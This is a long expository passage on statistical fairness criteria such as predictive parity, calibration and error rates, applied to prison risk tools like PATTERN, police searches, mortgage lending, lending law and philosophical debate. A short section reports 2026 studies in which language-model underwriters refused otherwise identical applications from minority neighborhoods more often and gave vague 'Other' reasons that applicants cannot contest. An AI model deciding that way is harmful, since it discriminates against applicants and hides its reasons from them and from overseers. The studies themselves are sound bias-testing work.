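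Using the same standard as Flores and colleagues, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that the risk assessment tool they studied predicted arrest well for both Black and white offenders, and that a given score meant essentially the same chance of arrest in both groups. Black offenders' average score was about a third of a standard deviation higher, and criminal history accounted for two thirds of that difference.

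If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, such a difference in averages means that a cutoff flagging 30 percent of white offenders flags about 43 percent of Black offenders. The PCRA could therefore be well calibrated by race and still place a much larger share of Black offenders under strict supervision. It was less well calibrated by sex. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) found in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* that the tool, which does not use sex, overestimated women's risk of arrest.

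PATTERN has clearer problems with race. The next table shows results for its general tool for men, including the share at each risk level who were rearrested or returned to custody.

| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% |
| Recidivism at minimum risk | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Recidivism at low risk | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
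| Recidivism at medium risk | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| Recidivism at high risk | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| PPV | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
| NPV | 74% | 72% | 73% | 47% |
| FPR | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% |
| FNR | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% |

Black men had a higher base rate than white men but a lower PPV. Camp's result leads us to expect the opposite from a calibrated score, and the rates at each level confirm that this score was not calibrated across the two groups. Black men reoffended less often than white men at all four levels, the reverse of the pattern for COMPAS.

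The National Institute of Justice also compared people with the same PATTERN score. On the general tool, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Asian men were 9.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Results for women were similar. Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely. Asian women were also estimated to be less likely to reoffend than white women, but there were only 96 of them and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

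These figures measure over- and underprediction relative to white people. A PATTERN score is a number of points, not a probability, so the same result could equally be described as underprediction for white men.

Base rates explain much less of the gap in error rates for PATTERN than for COMPAS. Black men's FPR was 2.1 times that of white men. If the PPV and FNR had been equal across the two groups, Chouldechova's identity implies that the difference in base rates would have made Black men's FPR only 1.3 times as high. Their lower PPV multiplies the ratio by another 1.3, and their lower FNR multiplies it by 1.2. Northpointe could defend COMPAS by pointing to its nearly equal PPVs, but PATTERN's general tool can't be defended that way.

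The violence tool is biased in the opposite direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence, and their PPV was 36 percent, compared with 27 percent for white men. A prisoner needs a minimum or low rating on both tools to earn the extra credit. If the Bureau made each tool equally reliable for Black and white men, it would be stricter toward Black men on the violence tool and more lenient toward them on the other.

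### What the Justice Department changed

Some of PATTERN's early problems were simple mistakes. WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* reports that NPR found math errors that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) says the Bureau of Prisons automated the scoring in June 2021 to remove data-entry errors, and announces a new version with different weights for some items. But the new version neither solved nor worsened the racial differences in prediction.

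The Attorney General also raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on the general tools in April 2022, so that more prisoners could earn the extra credit. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the change narrowed the racial gaps in eligibility, except the one between white and Hispanic women, which stayed the same. Even with the new cutoffs, the general tool rated 59 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men as medium or high risk at their last assessment before release.

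Moving the cutoff changes who loses credit, but a Black man and a white man with 45 points each have the same chance of reoffending as before. The Justice Department acknowledged that the new cutoffs would not directly correct the racial difference in prediction. In the 2024 review, overprediction for Black men and women had grown since the previous year, and the National Institute of Justice called racial differences in prediction its leading concern about PATTERN.

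The Bureau is also trying to collect data on reconvictions, which might replace rearrests as the outcome. The effect of that change is hard to predict. If police detect a larger share of Black people's offenses, as they seem to do with drug crimes, the arrest data overstate Black men's PPV and understate the overprediction.

The Bureau uses separate tools for men and women, but not for racial groups. Scoring each race separately on the general tool would help Black and Hispanic men but hurt Native American men. Native American men rated low risk reoffended 56 percent of the time, about as often as Black men rated medium risk. To make a low rating equally reliable across races, the Bureau would have to take the extra credit away from many Native American men who now earn it.

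### Tools that nobody has tested on a group

PATTERN's reviewers could measure its errors for Native Americans because they had outcome data. The Canadian prison service had no such evidence for the tools at issue in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on people who were not Indigenous, and the service had known of concerns about this since 2000.

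A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that the service had breached this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including discrimination, because he had not shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

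The ruling concerns the duty to test a tool and does not require equal PPVs. Starting with testing is sensible because, without evidence, we can't tell which way a tool errs. PATTERN underestimated the general risk of Native Americans relative to white people, although many people would expect an untested tool to exaggerate an Indigenous prisoner's risk. Testing could therefore lead to harsher treatment of the group that asked for it.

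### A 2025 study that reversed the labels

Even a tested tool can be misjudged if it is unclear which prediction was tested. Joshi trained four models on National Institute of Justice data about released prisoners and tested them for bias against Black people. The study reports 250,000 people, but its tables add up to 25,750.

Joshi treats not reoffending as the positive outcome. The text defines predictive parity as an equal chance of belonging to the positive class among people predicted to be in the negative class, but the formula gives the share of people predicted *not* to reoffend who do not reoffend. That share is the NPV when reoffending is the positive outcome, as it is for the other tools discussed here. The next table translates the main results.

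| Joshi's term | Standard name if reoffending is positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Equal NPV | 1.2 to 5.0 points higher for white people |
| Negative predictive value | PPV | 0.8 to 1.8 points higher for white people in three models, 0.4 points higher for Black people in the fourth |
| False positive rate | FNR | 1.8 to 2.9 points higher for white people in three models, 0.1 points higher for Black people in the fourth |
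| False negative rate | FPR | 4.2 to 8.8 points higher for Black people |

Joshi concludes from the first row that the models violate predictive parity in a way that is unfair to white people. Becker's outcome test uses the same reasoning. As with loans, the difference could arise even if everyone were held to the same standard.

The second row measures predictive parity, if that means equally reliable predictions of reoffending. All four models come close to it, with gaps of less than two points. The largest differences are in the false positive rate (FPR). Black people who would not reoffend were more likely to be flagged than white people who would not reoffend.

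The reported significance of the smaller gaps is also doubtful. The random forest model predicted that about 4,100 white and 4,600 Black people would not reoffend. With groups of that size, chance alone would often produce a 1.2-point gap in NPV, yet Joshi reports a test statistic of 14, which would practically rule out chance. The five-point gap in the logistic regression model is too large to attribute to chance.

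### Police searches

For police searches, the PPV is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. Economists have applied Becker's outcome test to the police by comparing hit rates.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, studied 1,590 searches on a Maryland highway. Black people made up about 18 percent of drivers there but 63 percent of those searched. The hit rate, the share of searches that found contraband, was 34 percent for Black drivers, 32 percent for white drivers and 11 percent for Hispanic drivers. They concluded that the searches showed no prejudice against Black drivers, but the low hit rate for Hispanic drivers suggested prejudice against them.

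They trusted the averages because, in their model, officers search the drivers most likely to be carrying drugs, and drivers who expect to be searched carry drugs less often. This continues until every kind of driver that police search is equally likely to be carrying drugs. The average search is then as likely to succeed as the least promising one, so infra-marginality disappears. But this works only if drivers know how likely they are to be searched and adjust their behavior.

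The result also depends on what counts as a hit. Knowles and colleagues found that if officers cared only about large amounts of drugs, the same test would suggest bias against white drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina without assuming that drivers respond in this way. Their statistical model, the threshold test, estimates how likely a driver must seem to be carrying contraband before officers will search. The next table shows these estimated thresholds.

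| Measure | White drivers | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stopped drivers searched | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Hit rate | 32% | 29% | 19% |
| Estimated threshold for a search | 15% | 7% | 6% |

The hit rates alone suggest a small bias against Black drivers and a larger one against Hispanic drivers. But the threshold test found that officers searched both groups on less than half the evidence they required for white drivers. Black drivers' hit rate stayed close to white drivers' because many of the Black drivers searched had a chance of carrying contraband far above the 7 percent threshold, which raised the average.

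PPVs can therefore be nearly equal across groups even when police apply very different search standards to them. Gaebler and Goel's objection to such estimates makes the size of the difference less certain. A lower threshold also doesn't establish an officer's motive. If police search on weaker evidence in neighborhoods with more crime, and stop more Black drivers there, a citywide estimate could show a lower threshold for Black drivers even if each officer treats everyone alike.

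## How does the question arise in lending?

Economists have applied Becker's outcome test to police searches, and it was also central to a long dispute about mortgages. A positive prediction here means that an applicant is predicted to repay and is approved, so the PPV is the repayment rate among approved borrowers.

### Two groups of applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, and 90 percent of those in A and 80 percent of those in B would repay. The table shows one set of decisions for A and two possible sets for B.

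| Measure | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with A's predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 850 | 700 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 855 | 760 | 665 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 45 | 90 | 35 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 45 | 40 | 135 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 55 | 110 | 165 |
| PPV | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| NPV | 55% | 73% | 55% |
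| FPR | 45% | 45% | 18% |
| FNR | 5% | 5% | 17% |

With equal error rates, the PPV is 95 percent in A and 89 percent in B. Lenders usually quote the default rate, which is one minus the PPV, or 5 percent in A and 11 percent in B. A lender would therefore see B's loans as about twice as risky, even though the PPVs look fairly close.

When predictive values are equal, approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay, but the lender refuses 135 people in B who would have repaid, three times as many as in A. The group with the lower base rate has more of these false negatives, whereas in criminal justice equal predictive values leave the group with the higher base rate with more false positives, who lose their freedom.

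### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. It can measure the PPV from its own records, but the NPV, FPR and FNR all depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the last column of the table, the lender sees 700 loans and 35 defaults. The FNR is 31 percent if all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, and zero if none would have. The true FNR is 17 percent, but the lender can't work that out from its records.

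An auditor can check predictive parity from the lender's records alone. To check error rates, the auditor also needs reject inference, an estimate of whether refused applicants would have repaid. Leaving these applicants out is a common shortcut, but it can mislead because lenders don't approve people at random.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of American mortgages, used two other methods. The first was to check whether refused applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line. This was possible because more than 90 percent of mortgage applicants had some loan or card on their credit report. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these other debts was highly correlated with defaulting on the mortgage.

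The second method relied on the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators examine whether banks serve their whole communities. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination. The bank would otherwise have narrowly refused these extra borrowers, so their defaults indicate the risk of applicants near the approval threshold.

Both methods give incomplete evidence. A refused applicant who keeps up with a car loan might still have struggled with a mortgage on top of it, and the examinations provide little information about people far below the threshold.

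### The mortgage default studies of the 1990s

In 1992, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported that Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants were about 60 percent more likely to be refused than comparable white applicants. Several columnists, including Becker, replied that the researchers should have applied the outcome test by comparing default rates.

Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, compared default rates by race for nearly 220,000 loans from 1987 to 1989, all insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). By early 1993, 9.0 percent of Black borrowers with loans from 1987 had defaulted, compared with 4.3 percent of white borrowers. In the terms used here, the PPVs were 91 and 96 percent.

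After they adjusted for income, assets, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the neighborhood and many other factors, the gap shrank to about 2 percentage points. Their estimates imply that the odds of default were about 1.4 times as high for Black borrowers as for similar white borrowers on loans from 1987 and 1988, and 1.9 times as high on loans from 1989. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias in mortgage lending.

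Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, accepted the figures but rejected the conclusion because of infra-marginality. If Black applicants are less creditworthy on average, those approved can default more often than other borrowers even when lenders hold them to a higher standard.

In *What Constitutes Evidence of Discrimination in Lending?*, Ferguson and Peters (1995) use a model of bank lending to show that if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, equal default rates imply discrimination against them, and equal refusal rates imply discrimination against the majority. On this view, predictive parity is a warning sign of discrimination against the minority. In the table, for example, B's repayment rate matches A's only because the lender is stricter with B.

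The R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* defends the opposite position, that a group has a complaint only if its default rate is lower than other groups'. The institute means risk-adjusted default rates, so its argument depends on whether the adjustment works. Berkovec and colleagues also knew that raw averages could mislead, so they adjusted for many factors. The remaining dispute is whether the factors they could not observe were similar for Black and white borrowers.

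Yinger considered this implausible in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*. Neither lenders nor researchers can tell, for instance, whether a borrower has relatives who would help with missed payments. Since the recorded characteristics of minority borrowers were less favorable on average, the unrecorded ones probably were too. The FHA data also lacked credit histories. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission inflated the effect of race by up to 40 percent, which was not enough to explain the whole effect.

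Yinger also objected that the studies measured defaults by counting foreclosures. A lender that offers new payment schedules to white borrowers but forecloses on Black ones will record more "defaults" by Black borrowers. He added that lenders care about how much they lose in a default as well as how often defaults happen. He cited a study in which expected losses were lower for Black borrowers, but Berkovec and colleagues found that losses tended to be higher.

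The default studies are good evidence that any discrimination was too weak to make approved Black borrowers safer than white ones, but they can't establish that there was none. Berkovec and colleagues pointed out that the Boston study has the reverse weakness. If minority applicants are worse on characteristics the data don't record, a study of refusals will tend to overstate discrimination, and a study of defaults will tend to understate it.

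### Do equal credit scores mean equal risk?

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) compared people with similar credit scores instead of people with loans from the same program. The Board's staff took a nationally representative sample of 301,536 credit records from June 2003, matched it to personal data from the Social Security Administration, and checked who had fallen seriously behind on at least one account by December 2004. Because any account counted, they did not have to guess how people would have repaid loans they were refused. But the sample could not include people without a credit record.

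In every group, people with higher scores fell behind less often. But the scores underpredicted default for Black people, single people and residents of low-income neighborhoods, who fell behind more often than others with similar scores. They overpredicted default for Asian people, married people and immigrants.

This resembles the pattern for COMPAS, where Black defendants had somewhat more arrests than white defendants at each risk level. With one cutoff for everyone, approved Black borrowers would have a lower repayment rate than approved white borrowers because they have lower scores on average and default more often at a given score. A lender that used race to correct for the difference in defaults at a given score would require higher scores from Black applicants.

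The staff also tested whether anything in a credit record stood in for race. They built their own scoring model, then estimated it again using only people of a single race. In the second version, a factor that predicted default only by revealing race would lose its weight. The scores barely changed. Avery, Brevoort and Canner likewise found no such effect for race or sex in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2010).

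Both studies found that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, which made young people's scores somewhat too high and older people's slightly too low. Correcting this would have lowered the scores of recent immigrants, whose credit records resemble those of young people. But recent immigrants were already doing better than their scores predicted, so the correction would have made their scores less accurate.

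Loan terms may also affect repayment. Black borrowers appeared to pay higher interest on car and installment loans than white borrowers with the same score. A critic quoted in the Daily Herald argued that if Black borrowers pay more than necessary for mortgages, the extra debt contributes to their higher delinquency. If so, what lenders charge causes part of the gap in repayment between Black and white borrowers.

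### Noisier scores for people with thin files

Blattner and Nelson offer another explanation for why people with equal scores may not be equally risky. They linked TransUnion's credit records for 50 million people to data on homes, lenders and demographics, and inferred race from names and addresses. They then measured how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, ranked mortgage applicants, using the chance that a person who repays has a higher score than one who defaults. That chance was 7 percent lower among minority applicants than among others, and 9 percent lower among applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes than among the rest.

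Uncertain predictions stay close to the group average. As a result, members of a group with a higher average risk tend to default more often than others with the same high score, even if the score is too high as often as it is too low. Blattner and Nelson reproduced the observed gaps in simulations that contained only noise. The Federal Reserve's findings therefore do not prove that scores are systematically biased in favor of Black borrowers.

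The gap in accuracy between groups hardly changed when Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave smaller groups more weight, or used machine learning with 219 variables. About half of the gap came from differences in credit records. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files (few loans or few years of history), past defaults, or only one type of loan.

An auditor who checks only predictive parity will miss this problem. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 80 percent of whom would repay, and 95 percent of those approved in each group do repay. In the first group, full credit files let the lender identify 665 of the 800 good borrowers at that standard, as in the last column of the first table. If thin files let it identify only 400 in the second group, it refuses 400 good borrowers there and 135 in the first. The base rates and PPVs are the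 same, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the information.

Blattner and Nelson also built a model of the mortgage market in which minority applicants' scores were 2.2 times as noisy as other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been refused even though lending to them would have been efficient. These figures depend on assumptions about how risk and noise are distributed, and they show the benefit of fully equalizing precision, which would be difficult. They still suggest that a large part of the approval gap comes from lenders' uncertainty.

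### What fairness rules cost a lender

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the Federal Reserve's sample to compare five lending rules for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account as having defaulted. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers avoid default, so one default costs as much as about 4.6 good loans earn.

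| Rule | What is equal across races | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Repayment rate at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Threshold score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | Selection rate | 69.8% |

The rule that maximizes profit sets a separate threshold for each race, because the same score corresponds to different default rates in different racial groups. Using race adds only 0.7 percent to the lender's profit, so banning its use costs the lender very little. Under both the profit-maximizing rule and the ban, Black people who would not default had much more trouble getting a loan than others who would not default. Under demographic parity, the reverse was true.

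Equal opportunity removes that disparity for less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender cannot use its better information about white applicants. It has to classify every group as poorly as it classifies the one it understands least, and lending becomes slightly more conservative for good borrowers of every race.

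The profit figures are meant to illustrate the rules, not to predict real costs. Hardt and colleagues counted default on at least one account, rather than only on a new loan, to make the differences between the rules easier to see. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for ordinary loans, the chance of default was 18 percent by this broader measure but only about 2 percent for a new loan.

### Which criterion suits credit scoring?

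None of those five rules is predictive parity. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, considered it under the name "sufficiency" and judged it less suitable for lending than equal error rates. Their main reason, illustrated in the first table, is that approvals can be equally safe across groups while good borrowers in one group are refused far more often. They add that models trained for accuracy tend to meet it anyway, so requiring it would leave current lending practices in place.

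Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight methods of making lending fairer on seven data sets, which contained between 1,000 and 307,511 borrowers and compared people under 25 with older people. The methods reduced profit by an average of 22 percent. On average, every method also widened the gap in PPV compared with an ordinary model. They take the agreement between profit and equal PPV as a reason to doubt that equal PPV measures fairness. But a criterion can be both profitable and fair, and the argument about refusals is stronger.

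One method, which Kozodoi and colleagues treat as a way to equalize PPV, calibrated the scores separately for each age group. It widened the PPV gap by 85 percent. A likely reason is that calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs at a threshold, which Hardt and colleagues also point out.

Kozodoi and colleagues report that a lender can reduce discrimination "to a reasonable extent" at a modest price. Bringing the average gap in error rates below 20 points cost about 5 percent of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35 percent. But 20 points is a loose standard. In the first table, if group B had A's predictive values, it would just pass, because the gaps of 27 points in FPR and 12 in FNR average slightly less than 20. Their formula also lets some gaps cancel out, so a result of zero does not guarantee equal error rates. Their results for age may also not carry over to race.

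### Language models as underwriters

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports that mortgage lenders increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study tested four of these models on pairs of real mortgage applications that were financially identical, one from a mostly white neighborhood and one from a minority neighborhood. Across 267,936 decisions, three of the four models refused the application from the minority neighborhood significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

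Instructions to avoid bias did not consistently help and sometimes widened the gap. Across the models, the instructions also widened the gap in refusals where the reason given was "Other", which is vague and hard for an applicant to contest. The models' stated reasons for refusal rarely matched those of the real lenders.

The tests are strong evidence that these models treated equal applications unequally. They don't measure whether approvals were equally reliable, because that would require knowing who repaid. The four models are also small, open-weight and well behind the best current systems, so a lender using a stronger model might get different results.

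*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a related test in which a model judged mortgage applications with Black or white names. The researchers recorded each decision and how strongly the model favored approval at each credit score. The second measure can detect a preference that is too weak to change most decisions but could still matter for applicants near the approval threshold.

### One repayment standard or equal access?

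Lenders can defend using a single standard to approve everyone who is likely enough to repay, whatever their group. It treats people with the same risk alike. It also protects borrowers, because a default can harm them more than a refusal, as Kozodoi and colleagues note. A single standard does not guarantee predictive parity, but both concern whether approved loans are repaid rather than how many applicants who would have repaid are refused.

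In the first table, giving group B the same error rates as A, instead of the same predictive values, means approving 150 more people, of whom 95 repay and 55 default. With the costs that Hardt and colleagues assume, the lender loses more than two and a half times as much on the defaults as it earns on the loans that are repaid. The 55 people who default may also find it harder to borrow for years afterward.

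Critics point to the 95 people who would have repaid and argue that a low estimated chance of repayment often reflects past exclusion. Someone who is refused a loan today builds no credit history, so the next lender sees a thin file and is more likely to refuse too. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". A single standard can therefore pass old disadvantages on to new applicants, even if every lender applies it honestly.

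Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to collect better data. Under a single standard, good borrowers lose out when a lender can't recognize them, and they can do little about it. Equal opportunity shifts more of the loss to the lender. This incentive works only if better data are available at a reasonable price. The Federal Reserve Board suggested using records of rent and other regular bills, as well as immigrants' credit histories from their home countries.

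Statistics on scores, race and repayment cannot show whether a lender's score reflects race or a real difference in financial means. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which these statistics are identical. In one, the score uses a trait such as a distant ancestor's profession, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals race. In the other, the score uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and also differs by race. Most people would object more to the first score, but any test based only on these statistics gives the same result for both.

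### Credit discrimination law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other protected traits, and the Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans. Setting a different threshold for each race is disparate treatment, or treating similar applicants differently because of a protected trait. This is generally illegal even if the aim is to equalize repayment rates or error rates. An ordinary American lender could use only the race-blind rule among the five that Hardt and colleagues compared.

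A second theory, disparate impact, covers policies that apply to everyone but disproportionately harm a protected group without a sufficient business reason. These cases usually start from differences in approval rates, so they are closer to statistical parity than to predictive parity. A lender can defend a score by showing that it predicts default, but may still lose if another method would serve the business as well with less harm.

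The federal government largely abandoned the disparate impact theory in 2026. On April 22, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that effectively removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The rule differs little from the Bureau's November 2025 proposal and takes effect on July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). According to KPMG (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, and that this phrase does not refer to effects.

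In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

The CFPB's rule also narrows the main exception to the ban on group-specific terms. That exception lets lenders create special purpose credit programs for groups with poor access to credit, but under the rule for-profit lenders may no longer define these programs by certain protected traits. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written by consumer advocates, concludes that the rule practically eliminates such for-profit programs.

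Courts may not accept the Bureau's interpretation. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, and the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims.

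States can also set their own rules, which may place conflicting demands on lenders. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the state's rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The risk is real if a lender can reduce the gap in approvals only by changing thresholds for some groups. But a lender could also use rent records or other information for all applicants, which would not require treating anyone differently by race.

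European Union law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services, including credit. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems include examining the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. None of these laws requires equal PPVs or sets a limit on differences in error rates.

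## Is equal reliability what fairness requires?

Lending law doesn't require equal PPVs, so anyone who wants them has to argue that fairness requires them. Philosophers and legal scholars have debated this since the COMPAS dispute, and psychologists had a similar debate about educational tests around 1970. In the examples here, a positive prediction means a prediction of rearrest in criminal justice and of repayment in lending.

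### The case for equal reliability

The main argument for equal reliability is that a prediction should mean the same thing whoever it is about. If positive predictions are less reliable for one group, as in the parole example, a board that knows this has reason to give them less weight for that group, while a board that doesn't may treat the group's members as more dangerous than they are.

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) explains why a score that means different things for different groups is harmful even if nobody discounts it. Suppose a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only a 60 percent chance for Black defendants. If a court detains everyone who scores 8, each detention has a 20 percent chance of being a mistake for a white defendant and a 40 percent chance for a Black defendant. With a calibrated score, the court could get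 the same result by detaining Black defendants at 6 and white defendants at 8, a rule few people would defend.

This is a good argument for calibration within groups, but a weaker one for predictive parity. In the first lending example, a single threshold on a calibrated score gave unequal PPVs, even though the lender treated people with the same score alike. The different PPVs would mislead a loan officer who saw only the word "approve". But the officer could avoid this by looking at the score, whereas raising group B's PPV to match A's meant refusing 30 more people in B.

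### A reliable score that ignores useful information

Calibration isn't enough for fairness either. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Sharad Goel argues that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable", an objection he developed with Sam Corbett-Davies. One reason is that a calibrated score can be much cruder than it needs to be.

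Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from their neighborhood alone, and approves anyone whose chance is at least 70 percent. In the North 80 percent of applicants repay, and in the South 50 percent do. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 800 in the North and 200 in the South, and group B has 200 in the North and 800 in the South.

The lender could also ask about income. Applicants with steady incomes repay 90 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, wherever they live. In both groups, 80 percent of applicants in the North and 20 percent in the South have steady incomes.

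| Measure | A, neighborhood only | B, neighborhood only | A, with income | B, with income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 200 | 680 | 320 |
| Defaults | 160 | 40 | 68 | 32 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| NPV | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| TPR | 86% | 29% | 83% | 51% |
| Correct predictions | 74% | 56% | 80% | 70% |

Both scores satisfy conditional use accuracy equality exactly. But a lender using the neighborhood score refuses 200 people with steady incomes, 160 of them in B, and approves 200 people without steady incomes, 160 of them in A. If the lender asks about income, it still makes 1,000 loans, but defaults fall by half and 120 more loans go to B.

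A lender that wanted to keep group B out could choose the neighborhood score on purpose and still pass an audit of its predictive values. The thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied are a more innocent problem, because the lender lacks the information. Long accepts that people can complain about a tool that is needlessly inaccurate or was chosen to disadvantage them, and therefore treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

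A tool can also use all the available information and still place most of the mistaken detentions on one group. In the earlier example, predictive values were equal, but one group had three times as many false positives as the other.

### Hellman on belief and action

The legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive values and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive values help us decide what to believe about a person. Fairness usually concerns how we treat people, which also depends on the consequences of being wrong.

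In one of her examples, a family with a baby finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. With the same degree of belief, she should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

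Hellman imagines a disease test that is about equally reliable for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Its PPV is 75 percent for Greens and 76 percent for Blues, and its NPV is 70 percent for Greens and 72 percent for Blues. But 59 percent of healthy Greens test positive, compared with 8 percent of healthy Blues. The similar predictive values help a doctor who doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, because the doctor can trust the result to about the same degree either way, but the doctor can't use them to judge whether the test treats Greens fairly.

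Hellman also asks whether unequal reliability is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on the kind of mistake the exam makes. If some poorly prepared men get good grades, well-prepared men can no longer distinguish themselves from them. But if the reader of the grades doesn't know anyone's sex, well-prepared women can't distinguish themselves from those men either. Hellman concludes that the students with a complaint are the well-prepared ones, whatever their sex.

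She treats a difference in the balance of false positives and false negatives as a sign that something may be wrong, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, but she does not require equal error rates. In her example, the Greens have 3.3 false positives for each false negative and the Blues have 0.23. This difference can't prove unfairness, because the balance also depends on the base rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they similarly treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence that someone does not.

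Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the tool more accurate by using race to determine which other facts count. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people, and a tool that did not use race would have to give housing the same weight for both groups.

The distinction between belief and action is useful, but it gives less support to error rates as a measure of fairness than it seems to. Hellman herself says that what we should do depends on what we believe and on the stakes. When the stakes are the same, a mistaken belief about one group leads directly to worse treatment, as in Long's example of the score of 8. Error rates are also an imperfect measure of treatment because they can change even when the court treats everyone as before, as in Camp's example of extra arrests for minor offenses.

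### Long against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his main example, a professor grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and a grade of B counts as a positive prediction.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
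| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| PPV of a B grade | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

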